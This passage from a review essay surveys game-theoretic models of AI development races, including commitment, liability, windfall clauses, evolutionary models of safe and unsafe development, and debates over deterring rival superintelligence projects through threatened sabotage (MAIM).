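- **Cautious public entry.** A government project that put safety first could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful. But it would also be one more competitor, so much depends on whether it would stay cautious when it was about to lose.
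- **Commitment.** If one firm can convince the others that it will move slowly and spend more on safety, they should slow down too, and all of them may be better off.

The benefit of one company committing to a slower pace depends on how much the others slow down in response. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies that choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. The race begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing companies reach the end in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three followed a common rule chosen to maximise their combined payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%. When only one company adopts the slower pace, the others slow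 down only partly, and the industry gets much less of the benefit.

Gan offers his figures as illustrations, not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He sets the strength of the contest so that racing companies spend half of their computing power on capability research. He then divides the extra danger between two causes: the contest itself, and the fact that each company bears only part of the risk it creates. The contest accounts for 65% of the extra danger on average if full-speed development carries a 75% risk, and 44% if it carries a 25% risk. If the race takes less than about 13 months at full speed, no strength of contest makes his companies spend half of their computing power on capability research.

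### The effect of an extra competitor

Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion a year before he and two co-authors found that more firms make the race riskier. In the 2025 model, each player chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but if any player loosens them past an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe. Otherwise, the players compete for a prize, which the player with the strongest technology is most likely to win.

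A player who is stricter than the least restrained rival gives up some chance of winning without making anybody safer. So in equilibrium all players choose the same level of restriction, even if some care much less about winning. The player who values the prize most determines how reckless that level is. Polborn cites an example from the Manhattan Project, where the physicist Arthur Compton at first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to risk a bomb that might ignite the oceans. A player who kept to that view would put no value on the prize, but this caution would be useless if even one rival were eager to win.

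In Polborn's numerical example, catastrophe is most likely with two players. The example assumes that the most eager player values winning at a tenth of what it would lose in a catastrophe, and that risk rises steadily as players loosen their restrictions. If small differences in strength have a large effect on who wins, the chance of catastrophe is 42% with two players, 32% with five and 21% with ten. A single player would take no risk, since it would win anyway.

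Extra players help in Polborn's model but usually make matters worse in Armstrong and colleagues' *Racing to the Precipice*. In both models, a competitor that cuts safety improves its chance of winning but raises the risk of catastrophe. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the extra risk counts only if that team wins. With two teams of unknown capability, each wins half of the time, but with ten, each wins a tenth of the time, so the danger from a team's own carelessness matters less to it. The benefit of cutting safety stays the same. Polborn's players suffer from crossing the threshold whether or not they would have won, so the expected harm from carelessness hardly changes as players join. The benefit shrinks, because a slightly stronger technology is less likely to beat nine rivals than one.

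The result therefore depends on whether a losing competitor's technology can also cause the catastrophe, and on all players facing the same threshold. In Polborn's model, ten equally careful players are exactly as dangerous as two, because either all of them are past the threshold or none is. If each company's AI could go wrong for its own reasons, ten companies would create more chances for disaster than two. Gan tries two versions of this. In the first, the industry's total danger at a given pace stays fixed as companies join, and each company races harder. In the second, each company brings its own fixed amount of danger, and companies may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculates.

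Polborn's figures also describe the most careful equilibrium. It is always an equilibrium too for everyone to be totally reckless, because nobody gains by being the only careful player. If the slightest advantage is almost certain to decide who wins, total recklessness is the only equilibrium, however many players there are. A regulator would need more than this model to justify adding competitors to a two-company race.

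### Deploying first at a loss

Like Polborn's players, the states in Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, all suffer if anyone's AI goes wrong. But they choose when to deploy AGI, and waiting gives them more time for safety research. Let V be the value of AGI, π the chance that it is safe, I the cost of deploying it and D the cost of a catastrophe to each state. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

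- Deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so a state comparing them can ignore it. The state prefers to deploy first whenever V is greater than I/π. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect".

Suppose that π is 80% and I is 10. The table shows how valuable AGI must be before each condition holds.

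| Condition | D = 500 | D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying first beats letting the rival do so | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| The state that deploys breaks even | 137.5 | 262.5 |
| The two states together break even | 262.5 | 512.5 |

If AGI is worth 50 and D is 500, a state that deploys expects to lose 70, but a state that lets its rival deploy expects to lose 100. Both states therefore hurry to deploy AGI, even though each expects this to harm it. Tan calls the range of values between the first two rows the "suicide region". It grows as catastrophe becomes more damaging, because the value in the second row rises and the value in the first doesn't.

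This is why "warning shots" fail in Tan's model. A warning shot is a serious but survivable AI accident that might frighten states into cooperating. If it only convinces both states that D is 1,000 rather than 500, the point at which they deploy stays at 12.5. It can even make them more eager to deploy if each believes that its own AI is safer than its rival's. Suppose each state puts π at 80% for its own AI and 70% for its rival's. When D is 500, deploying first prevents an expected loss of 0.1 × 500 = 50, which is more than the cost of deploying. Each state would then deploy even a worthless AGI to stop the other from doing so, and a higher D would strengthen that incentive.

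The cancellation effect depends on the assumption that if one state doesn't deploy, the other will. Tan defends this by saying that he is describing a race already under way, in which rivals accelerate by default. But suppose that a state thinks its rival might wait too, and that mutual waiting is worth 0 to each. The payoffs then form a stag hunt, in which waiting is better than losing 70 by deploying if the rival is likely enough to wait. If each state has an equal chance of being first when both try to deploy, a state should wait if it is more than 18% sure that its rival will. When D rises to 1,000, that threshold falls to 8%. A warning shot would then make restraint easier. Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that a high enough risk rules out racing when firms can observe each other and pause at any time. Whether a bigger catastrophe deters anyone therefore depends on whether the parties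 still think the race can be stopped.

Tan makes a similar point about monitoring. A state that knows its rival is years from deployment can wait, even in the suicide region. If the rival is about to deploy, the same monitoring may set off a last-minute sprint.

His first remedy is a liability that falls only on the state or company that deploys. Its rival doesn't share this cost, so the cost doesn't cancel out. A liability of 2D, on top of the deployer's own loss, makes the deployer wait until the two players combined would break even. In the example, that means waiting until AGI is worth 262.5 rather than 12.5. The factor of two comes from counting both players' losses, so the liability would have to be larger if the harm also fell on outsiders.

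Nobody could collect damages after human extinction, so Tan wants developers to hand over the money before deployment. They would forfeit it if they deployed without independent safety certification, whether or not anything went wrong. But his formula charges the liability only when the AI turns out to be unsafe. If developers were certain to lose the money for deploying without certification, the required sum would be multiplied by 1 − π, which would reduce it from 1,000 to 200 in the example. Tan acknowledges that a developer may be unable to post the larger sum when D is the cost of a global catastrophe, and the same may be true of the smaller one. He thinks the rule is more useful for accidents that people would survive, and that a partial liability would still delay deployment somewhat. If the developers are two rival states, it is also unclear who would hold the money.

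### Sharing the prize

Liability makes unsafe deployment more expensive but leaves the prize unchanged. Tan's other remedy is to guarantee the loser a share of the benefits. With the numbers used above (π at 80%, I at 10 and D at 500), giving the loser a quarter raises the deployment point only from 12.5 to 25. Raising it to 262.5 takes a share of about 48%. The prize must be shared almost equally because the catastrophe is so much larger than the cost of deploying.

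Gan considers a more radical option, in which every company publishes its capability research immediately. No company could then get ahead of the others, and each would bear the full danger created by its own research, so all of them would slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated. In practice, open-source releases are late and incomplete, and foreign competitors can read them too.

A windfall clause is a promise by AI developers to give away a large part of any extraordinary profits. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020, mainly to spread the benefits of AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model, where it also makes the race safer. If the winner gives part of the prize to causes that the losers value, the gap between winning and losing shrinks, which has the same effect as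 reducing enmity.

In the earlier race, the leader has an advantage of 0.2, enmity is 0.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 60%. If all firms promise to donate half of the prize, and each values the donated half at 80% of what it would be worth to keep, effective enmity falls to 0.28. The leader can then raise its safety level to 0.72, which reduces the chance of catastrophe to 28%. The winner gives away half of the prize, but its expected payoff still rises from 0.40 to 0.65 because catastrophe is much less likely. The loser's expected payoff also rises, from 0.20 to 0.47. A pledge of about two thirds of the prize would make the leader completely safe.

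These benefits depend on where the money goes. If firms regarded the donations as no better than a catastrophe, the clause would have no effect on safety. When firms value the donations, Bova and colleagues find that they have the most to gain from joining when the race is most dangerous, and that they rarely want to withdraw after learning one another's capabilities. The clause could take effect only once every competitor has joined, to prevent any firm from holding out while others sign.

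Making sure that the winner pays is harder. O'Keefe and colleagues worried that a firm with such a windfall might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. Tan's solution for liability, collecting the money in advance, would not work well here because most of the windfall would not exist until somebody had won.

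## Repeated and evolutionary models of promises, rewards and penalties

In most of the contest models above, developers choose only once how careful to be, so they cannot reward a careful rival or punish a careless one. Real developers watch each other for years and release many products, so each can also influence the other by making its future behaviour depend on what the other does now.

### Meeting again

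Suppose two developers play the earlier prisoner's dilemma (R = 3, T = 4, P = 1, S = 0) repeatedly, with probability δ of another round after each one. Each holds back until the other races, then races in every later round.

A developer that breaks this arrangement gains T − R in the current round and loses R − P in every later one. The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so holding back is at least as good if

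(R − P) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ T − R, which simplifies to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With these numbers, δ must be at least 1/3. Conditional cooperation can then be a Nash equilibrium even though racing is the dominant strategy in any single round. But racing in every round is also an equilibrium, so repetition doesn't guarantee restraint. Repetition also helps only if the developers don't know which round is the last. If they do, both will race in that round because neither can be punished afterwards. Since both will race in the last round anyway, the threat of retaliation can't deter racing in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so they race from the start.

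A final prize can also undermine cooperation. Suppose the game ends with a prize V for the developer that is ahead, or V/2 for each if they are level. A developer that races for one round gets ahead, and if its rival then races at the same speed, the gap never closes. Racing first is therefore worth an extra V/2. If δ is 0.9, the developers can expect nine more rounds, so retaliation lowers the first racer's payoff by 9 × 2 = 18. This outweighs the immediate gain of 1 plus half of the prize only if V is below 34. Ten rounds of mutual restraint are worth 30 to each developer, so a prize only slightly larger than that is enough to end cooperation.

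### Copying whatever pays

The players in this calculation work out the consequences of their choices in advance. In evolutionary game theory, which biologists first used to study animal behaviour, members of a population instead play against each other and tend to copy strategies that earn more. In the usual version, a player compares its payoff with another player's, and is more likely to copy the other's strategy the more the other's payoff exceeds its own. Players also occasionally try a strategy at random. The researcher then calculates how much of the time each strategy prevails in the long run.

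Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, applied this method to AI races. In their model, developers from a population of typically 100 compete in pairs over W rounds, and each chooses between safe and unsafe development in every round. Safe development costs c and moves at speed 1. Unsafe development costs nothing and moves at a higher speed, s. The two developers share a market worth b per round in proportion to their speeds, and the first to finish wins a much larger prize, B. A developer that is always unsafe has a probability p_r of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned.

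If b is 4, c is 1 and s is 1.5, the payoffs in each round, before any setback, are:

- Both safe: 4/2 − 1 = 1
- Safe against an unsafe rival: 4/2.5 − 1 = 0.6
- Unsafe against a safe rival: 1.5 × 4/2.5 = 2.4
- Both unsafe: 4/2 = 2

Unsafe development is the dominant strategy here, but the round is a deadlock game, not a prisoner's dilemma, because mutual unsafe development gives a higher payoff (2) than mutual safety (1). Retaliation is therefore not a threat. The formula above would require δ to be at least 1.4/0.4 = 3.5, which is impossible for a probability. Unsafe development becomes a problem only once the risk of a setback is included. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* and *Humans Are More Diverse* use the same four payoffs and also add the risk separately.

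### When unsafe development is a problem

Han and colleagues judge each strategy by its average payoff per round over the whole race. The table gives these averages for a short race, where W is 100 and B is 10,000. When both developers are safe, each averages 50 per round from the prize and 1 from the market.

| Average payoff per round | p_r = 10% | p_r = 60% | p_r = 70% | p_r = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
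| Both safe (R) | 51 | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| Unsafe against safe (T) | 137 | 61 | 46 | 15 |
| Both unsafe (P) | 69 | 31 | 23 | 8 |
| Safe against unsafe (S) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Game | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Stag hunt |
| Strategy that tends to spread | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |

In a short race, two thresholds divide the values of p_r into three zones. When p_r is above 1 − 1/s (33% here), developers do better if they all develop safely. But safe development tends to spread only when p_r is above 1 − 1/(3s) (78%).

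In the "innovation zone", below 33%, unsafe development spreads and also pays developers better, so a rule against it would make them poorer. In the "dilemma zone", between 33% and 78%, developers copy each other into an outcome that is worse for all of them, so regulation can help. In the "compliance zone", above 78%, developers become safe without regulation. With five teams instead of two, the dilemma zone extends up to 94%, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, which then wins.

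The upper part of the dilemma zone, from about 67% to 78%, is a stag hunt. At 70%, a developer would choose safety if it were at least 81% sure that its rival would too, so reassurance could be enough. Han and colleagues also include a conditional cooperator, which is safe in the first round and then copies its rival's previous move. Conditional cooperation doesn't help anywhere in the zone, because an unsafe rival gets ahead in the first round and takes the whole prize.

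A threshold of 33% for the risk of disaster seems high, and it depends on how the model counts losses. A setback takes away only what the developer has earned. If the developer also lost nine times what it earns in a safe race, the threshold would fall to about 5%. The threshold also depends on averaging payoffs over rounds. Two unsafe developers finish in 67 rounds instead of 100, so the same prize counts for 1.5 times as much per round. That makes sense for a company that can go straight on to the next product race, but less sense for a technology that arrives only once. If developers counted their total payoff instead, the threshold would be below 1%.

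The calculation leaves out people outside the race. Han and colleagues do test a version in which a setback also destroys the rival's earnings, and find that the zones in a short race stay the same. That is only slightly reassuring, because a safe developer that has lost the race has almost nothing left to lose (0.6 per round in the table). *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) defends the focus on private risk by arguing that many of the most severe risks of advanced AI may fall first on its developers and immediate users. That is plausible for a faulty product, but risks that fall first on these groups can also reach other people. At a 10% risk, a disaster that did outsiders harm worth about two and a half times the prize would cancel out everything two developers gain by being unsafe. The innovation zone is therefore an argument against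 regulating recoverable business failures, and has little bearing on catastrophes that fall on everyone.

### Long races

The results change if the race is so long that the prize hardly matters. With W at a million, B adds only 0.01 per round, so developers' income comes almost entirely from the market. Two unsafe developers then earn more than two safe ones as long as p_r is below 50%. The conditionally safe strategy spreads once p_r is above 25%, so between 25% and 50% developers act safely even though they would earn more if they were both unsafe. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in such cases.

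The 25% figure depends on an odd feature of the payoff formulas. A conditionally safe developer that meets an unsafe rival is unsafe in every round after the first, yet it runs no risk of a setback. If it ran the same risk as its rival, the 25% would become 50%, and the excess caution would disappear.

Detecting unsafe development can also produce excess caution. In the model, customers have some chance of discovering it and rejecting the product for that round. If that chance is one half, always-safe developers spread in a long race at any level of risk, even though two unsafe developers would earn more than two safe ones when the risk is below 33%.

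In a short race, detection of this kind does almost nothing to deter unsafe development. At p_r = 60%, an unsafe developer still averages 60 against a safe rival even if customers reject its product in every round, while two safe developers average 51 each. The unsafe developer loses only its market income, which is small, and keeps the prize. A fine would also fail unless it were large enough to cancel the advantage of winning.

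The two extremes leave out much of the AI industry. Han, Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that existing race models largely assume one winner, while open-source and commercial AI models may continue to coexist and serve different customers. The more the market is divided in this way, the closer it is to the long race, where ordinary income can restrain developers.

### Slowing rivals down or helping them

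*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models penalties and rewards as changes in speed, because speed decides the short race. A punisher is always safe but slows down a rival that was unsafe in the previous round, losing some of its own speed in the process. A company might do this by reporting misconduct to the authorities or refusing to share knowledge.

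The simplest case is a penalty that slows both sides equally. If it takes 0.75 off each developer's speed, punishers tend to replace unsafe developers once p_r is above 67%, instead of 78%. If it takes off 1.5, neither developer can move, and punishers do better throughout the dilemma zone. Such a wasteful penalty works because a safe developer that is about to lose gives up very little by stopping the race. This is surprising, since punishment in ordinary social dilemmas usually has to hurt the target much more than the punisher.

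The weaker penalty is less convincing. An unsafe developer whose speed falls from 1.5 to 0.75 is still ahead of its punisher, whose speed falls from 1 to 0.25. It wins the same prize about twice as late, which lowers its payoff only because the model averages income over rounds. The stronger penalty avoids this weakness but raises the credibility problem that Schelling described. Punishers in an evolutionary model carry out their threats automatically, while a company's directors would have to decide to halt their own project.

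Penalties can also be too effective. If punishing slows the punisher by 0.3 and the unsafe developer by 1, the punisher moves at 0.7 and the unsafe developer at 0.5, so the punisher wins the race. Punishers then spread even in the innovation zone, where their success lowers everyone's income. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, again without considering outsiders.

Rewards avoid that problem. A rewarder always develops safely and gives up some speed to make a safe rival faster, for instance by lending staff or sharing knowledge. This improves on ordinary safe development only if the rival gains more speed than the rewarder loses. In one of the paper's examples, the rewarder loses 1.5 and the rival gains 3, and rewarders then tend to replace unsafe developers once p_r is above 44%. But two developers who help each other this much each move at 2.5, which is faster than an unsafe developer,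 so the trade-off between speed and safety effectively disappears. It is hard to think of a kind of help that could do this.

Rewarders also remain rare, because safe developers that accept help without giving any always do better. Unsafe developers can then replace safe ones, rewarders can replace unsafe ones, and free-riding safe developers can replace rewarders, which starts the cycle again. Han and colleagues prefer rewards for a technology whose dangers are still unknown, because a reward given by mistake does little harm in their model. They recommend penalties where the risk is known to be high. This advice is doubtful when a catastrophe is possible, since being wrong about the risk could do far more harm than losing some innovation.

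### Agreements that developers can refuse

A regulator that doesn't know the risk could also let developers decide whether to accept penalties. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two rivals that can agree before the race to act safely. The agreement takes effect only if both sign. If a signer then acts unsafely, its partner or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. Nobody penalises a developer that refuses to sign.

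The agreement works because most of the strategies that sign are safe only towards a rival that has also signed. At p_r = 60%, an unsafe developer that refuses to sign faces an unsafe rival and gets 31, instead of the 61 it would get against a safe one. If it signs and complies, it gets 51 minus a small cost of signing. At p_r = 10%, it gets 69 by refusing and 51 by signing, so it refuses. Developers therefore sign when they expect to gain from mutual safety, and no regulator has to estimate the risk.

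A weak sanction may not deter cheating. If an institution takes 1 off a cheat's speed, the cheat drops to 0.5 and loses the race. If it takes off only 0.5, the cheat moves at the same speed as its partner and wins because of its lead from the first round. The model's payoff formulas imply that cheating then gives a higher payoff than complying whenever p_r is below about 50%, which includes part of the dilemma zone. When partners do the punishing, some signers leave it to others because it slows the punisher too, and cheats can survive if it slows both equally.

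Han and colleagues suggest that ordinary legal contracts could enforce such agreements, though this would not help rival states. The case for letting developers refuse to sign also depends heavily on the risk falling only on the developer. If a developer's AI could harm millions of people, it is just as dangerous when the developer has openly declined to sign. Signers also drop their own precautions when a rival refuses, so one refusal makes both developers unsafe.

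### Catching violators in time

These penalties all rely on a developer seeing what its rival did in the previous round. If cheating is discovered late, an agreement can fail. Suppose that in a 100-round race, a compliant developer moves at a speed of 1 and a cheat at 1.5, and an institution cuts the cheat's speed by 1 as soon as it discovers the cheating. If discovery takes more than 50 rounds, the cheat is so far ahead that it still wins at a speed of 0.5. If the sanction cuts its speed by only 0.6, the institution has 16 rounds to discover the cheating. Faster monitoring and heavier penalties can therefore partly substitute for each other, and a regulator with weak penalties needs to find violations early.

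*Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) adds users and regulators to the population, each with their own payoffs, and finds that trustworthy AI also depends on regulators having a reason to enforce the rules. Governments can reward effective regulators, which works if the AI is not too risky for users, or users can trust AI only when its regulators are effective, which works if regulation is not too expensive. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), users deal with the same developer repeatedly and choose how often to check its system. Unsafe developers can persist or even dominate when enforcement is weak. Both models rely on customers who can withhold their trust, which puts little pressure on a project whose prize doesn't depend on customers.

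### A few influential companies

The models so far let any developer meet and imitate any other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, place developers on networks, where each competes with its neighbours and copies them. The results barely change on a grid where every developer has four neighbours, but they change considerably on "scale-free" networks, where most developers have few links and a few hubs have very many. On these networks, unsafe development becomes less common in the dilemma zone of a short race, though it doesn't disappear. In long races, risk-taking becomes more common, sometimes even where safety would be better.

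A developer's success in this model is the sum of its payoffs from all its races, so a hub can earn far more than its neighbours, and they tend to copy it. An unsafe hub loses income as its neighbours become unsafe too, whereas a safe hub gains income as its neighbours become safe. But when Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each developer's payoff by its number of links, the advantage of unequal networks largely disappears. The result therefore depends on developers copying the company with the highest total income rather than the highest income per competitor.

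The paper also models what happens when some developers are always safe, starting with the best connected, or hubs. A few safe hubs greatly reduce unsafe development in a short race. In a long race with a thousand developers, making only the largest hub safe is usually enough to make the entire population safe, even where this reduces innovation. This suggests that regulators should start with the most influential companies. But the effect requires their neighbours to copy them. A small company might adopt a large one's testing standards, or it might see that caution as a chance to overtake.

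It is unclear how well imitation describes AI companies. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, an imitation model fitted the participants' choices best when payoffs only weakly influenced copying and random switching was fairly common. There are also only a handful of leading AI companies, and their executives can plan ahead.

A more serious difficulty is that the players in these models compare expected payoffs, which include the risk of disasters that have not happened yet, while real companies mostly see actual results. At p_r = 90%, one unsafe developer in ten escapes a setback. Against a safe rival, that developer averages 152 per round, about three times what either of two safe developers earns. A company that copied the most successful competitor it could see would copy that one, even though unsafe development is by far the worse strategy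 on average. Companies also could not learn from a first disaster that ended the race for all of them.

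## Deterrence theory and the threat to disable a rival's AI project

If the United States or China races to build AI, only the other country can penalise it, and that country's leaders must decide to do so and live with the consequences. Deterrence theorists study when threats to impose such penalties work, and since 2025 analysts have argued about whether the theorists' Cold War ideas apply to AI.

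### What a deterrent threat needs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM*, an essay that gives one author's views and not those of the whole institute, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. The state making the threat must be able and willing to carry it out. The other state must be unable to commit the forbidden act without first crossing a line that both states understand and the threatening state can monitor. The penalty must outweigh what the other state hopes to gain, and its leaders must care about costs and benefits.

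The list leaves out assurance. A state has a reason to hold back only if doing so makes it safer, so it must believe that its rival won't attack anyway or use the pause to get ahead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful project is worth 100 to a state, and that an attack stops the project and does 100 of damage. If racing brings a 60% chance of attack, it is worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20, so holding back, at 0, is better. But if a state that holds back still has a 30% chance of being attacked by mistake, holding back is worth −30, and the same threat no longer deters the state from racing.

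### How nuclear retaliation meets these needs

A state has a secure second strike if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack for it to destroy the attacker's cities. Submarines and mobile launchers usually provide this, because an attacker would have to find them all at once. The line a rival must not cross is clear and easy to monitor, since nobody could overlook a nuclear attack or carry one out in unnoticeable steps. The penalty for crossing it is greater than almost any gain. The same weapons also provide assurance, because if neither side can disarm the other by striking first, neither has to strike early for fear of losing its chance to strike at all.

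Credibility is the weakest point because, as Schelling pointed out, retaliation is pointless once the harm is done. But an attacker would be unwise to assume its victim will reason so calmly.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects essays commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. In one essay, James Fearon stresses that nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. A state like North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and 2% of China's, would once have needed a powerful ally to survive, but its nuclear weapons now make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares older wars between great powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side wins. He compares nuclear confrontations to auctions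 in which each side bids by accepting more risk, so the side that cares more about the issue can outbid a stronger opponent.

### The argument for mutual sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a similar standoff is already forming around AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They call the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Their argument has four steps:

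1. A state's survival is in danger if a rival builds superintelligence alone. If the rival keeps control, it may be able to dominate everyone else. If it loses control, everyone is in danger. The likeliest route is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research on their successors. Even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of progress into a year.
2. Governments will see this coming and will not accept it.
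3. They can prevent it. Their options rise from spying through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres and, finally, wider hostilities. Moving a huge data centre underground would add years to its construction and still leave it open to hackers and disloyal staff.
4. A government that knows all this will not try to build superintelligence alone, because it expects its rivals to disable the project.

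Hendrycks and colleagues think that this standoff arises by default but has to be maintained, as nuclear deterrence did. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal, AI powers would likewise make clear which acts would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, leave them unfortified, and allow enough inspection for rivals to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. The standoff is meant to buy time rather than last for decades.

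The proposal tries to use the danger that Katzke and Futerman described, an attack on an unfinished project, to create stability. It also adds a penalty that falls only on the state that races, which Tan's model lacks. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a voluntary moratorium would be ineffective without a threat of force. They also reject an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, since China could watch the site by satellite and attack it.

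In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates the prediction that states will behave this way from the recommendation that they should. He considers the case in which the United States leads and China makes the threats. He estimates that there is about a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If it does so, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25%.

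The figures are one analyst's judgements, but they show that a conclusion can be unlikely even when each step towards it seems natural. They also leave out the best outcome, deterrence so effective that no attacks are needed, because it would fail Delaney's second condition as he defines it.

### Can sabotage stop a project?

Deterrence by denial convinces a rival that a forbidden act will fail, whereas deterrence by punishment threatens to leave the rival worse off even if the act succeeds. Sabotaging an AI project is a form of denial. MIRI's essay argues that sabotage would only cause delay, because developers watch their training runs closely and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached.

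This matters because the prize is large. Suppose that success is worth 100 and that a state whose project is sabotaged loses only the 10 it has invested. Racing is then worthwhile unless the chance of losing the project is above 91%. If the rival adds a further punishment of 90 to the sabotage, that threshold falls to 50%. A state that could not count on stopping a rival's project would therefore be tempted to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which makes a wider war more likely.

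Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that AI projects are unusually vulnerable because leading companies depend on enormous data centres, have weak security, and buy their chips through supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years. They add that protecting all of this would take time and money away from research. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, repeats the contrary judgement he reached earlier with two RAND colleagues, that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

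A delay might still prevent a monopoly on superintelligence. If the leader is six months ahead, a six-month setback removes its lead. But both sides could still go on to build superintelligence, and after the setback they could be level and close to finishing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader gives up the most safety in that situation.

### Would a government carry out the threat?

In one way, a threat of sabotage is more credible than a threat of nuclear retaliation. A government that believes a rival is about to gain power over it has a strong reason to act, because it could still prevent that outcome. But the rival has nuclear weapons too. Delaney notes that no two nuclear-armed rivals have yet fought a major direct war, and that China might reasonably expect fierce retaliation for a strike on American soil. A government would be more willing to consider cyberattacks, but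 they are also the easiest attacks to recover from.

A government that is willing to attack may still fail to deter a rival. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection by Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even then, because the racing state has to spend money on protection and may avoid the research methods most likely to provoke an attack. They also expect early, limited sabotage to show how far the other side is prepared to go. That may be right, but limited sabotage can also convince the target that it is already in a conflict and should finish its project quickly.

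No government is known to have given up an AI project because a rival threatened to disable it, so the case for MAIM depends on analogy. An analogy can show how a threat might work and which conditions it would need, but not how likely those conditions are to hold. Estimates of that likelihood change with the case chosen for comparison. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM resembles American action against Iran's nuclear programme more than it resembles nuclear retaliation, but Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to respond.

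Hendrycks and colleagues also mention that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States attacked neither country, and both became nuclear powers. These cases support the claim that people contemplate preventive attack when they fear a rival's new weapon. But they also show a government deciding to live with the weapon, and MAIM assumes that a government would not do this with superintelligence. Defenders of MAIM can answer that superintelligence would be worse than a rival's bomb, but if the two differ that much, the nuclear precedents no longer support MAIM.

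### Drawing a line that both sides can see

Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at an intelligence recursion, in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation without human help. They say disruption is clearly warranted at that point, and that most projections give rivals months or years to act. MIRI argues in its essay that this is far too late, since a recursion could move faster than spies and governments. MIRI also doubts that there is a line at all, because AI systems take over research gradually. A developer can move from 50% automation to 60% and then 70% without any single step that would justify an attack. Strategists call this "salami slicing". A developer can also move towards automated research without aiming for it, because a model that is better at ordinary programming will probably be better at AI research too.

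Deterrence may not require precise lines. The United States has never specified how destructive a cyberattack on its infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and Hendrycks and Khoja observe that no rival seems willing to test the threshold. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory, which face an uncertain but real chance of being shot down. In both examples, however, everyone can see what happened, even if they disagree about whether it went too far. With an AI project, rivals may be unsure both where the line is and what has happened.

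*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) addresses the second uncertainty. Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also depends on algorithms and training methods that leave no visible trace. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said it had surprised them. Development is spread over many companies and sites and can move quickly. Spying to monitor a rival also looks much like spying to steal its research.

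A government may miss a real breakthrough, or it may see a rival buy a large number of chips for commercial cloud services and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence. Because real recursions would be rare, false alarms could easily outnumber true ones. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival has begun a recursion, and that the government's intelligence service would notice a real one 90% of the time but would also mistake ordinary work for one 10% of the time. Only about a third of its alarms would then be genuine (0.045 out of 0.14). Reducing the false alarm rate to 1% would raise this to 83%, but governments would need to achieve that accuracy without having observed a real recursion.

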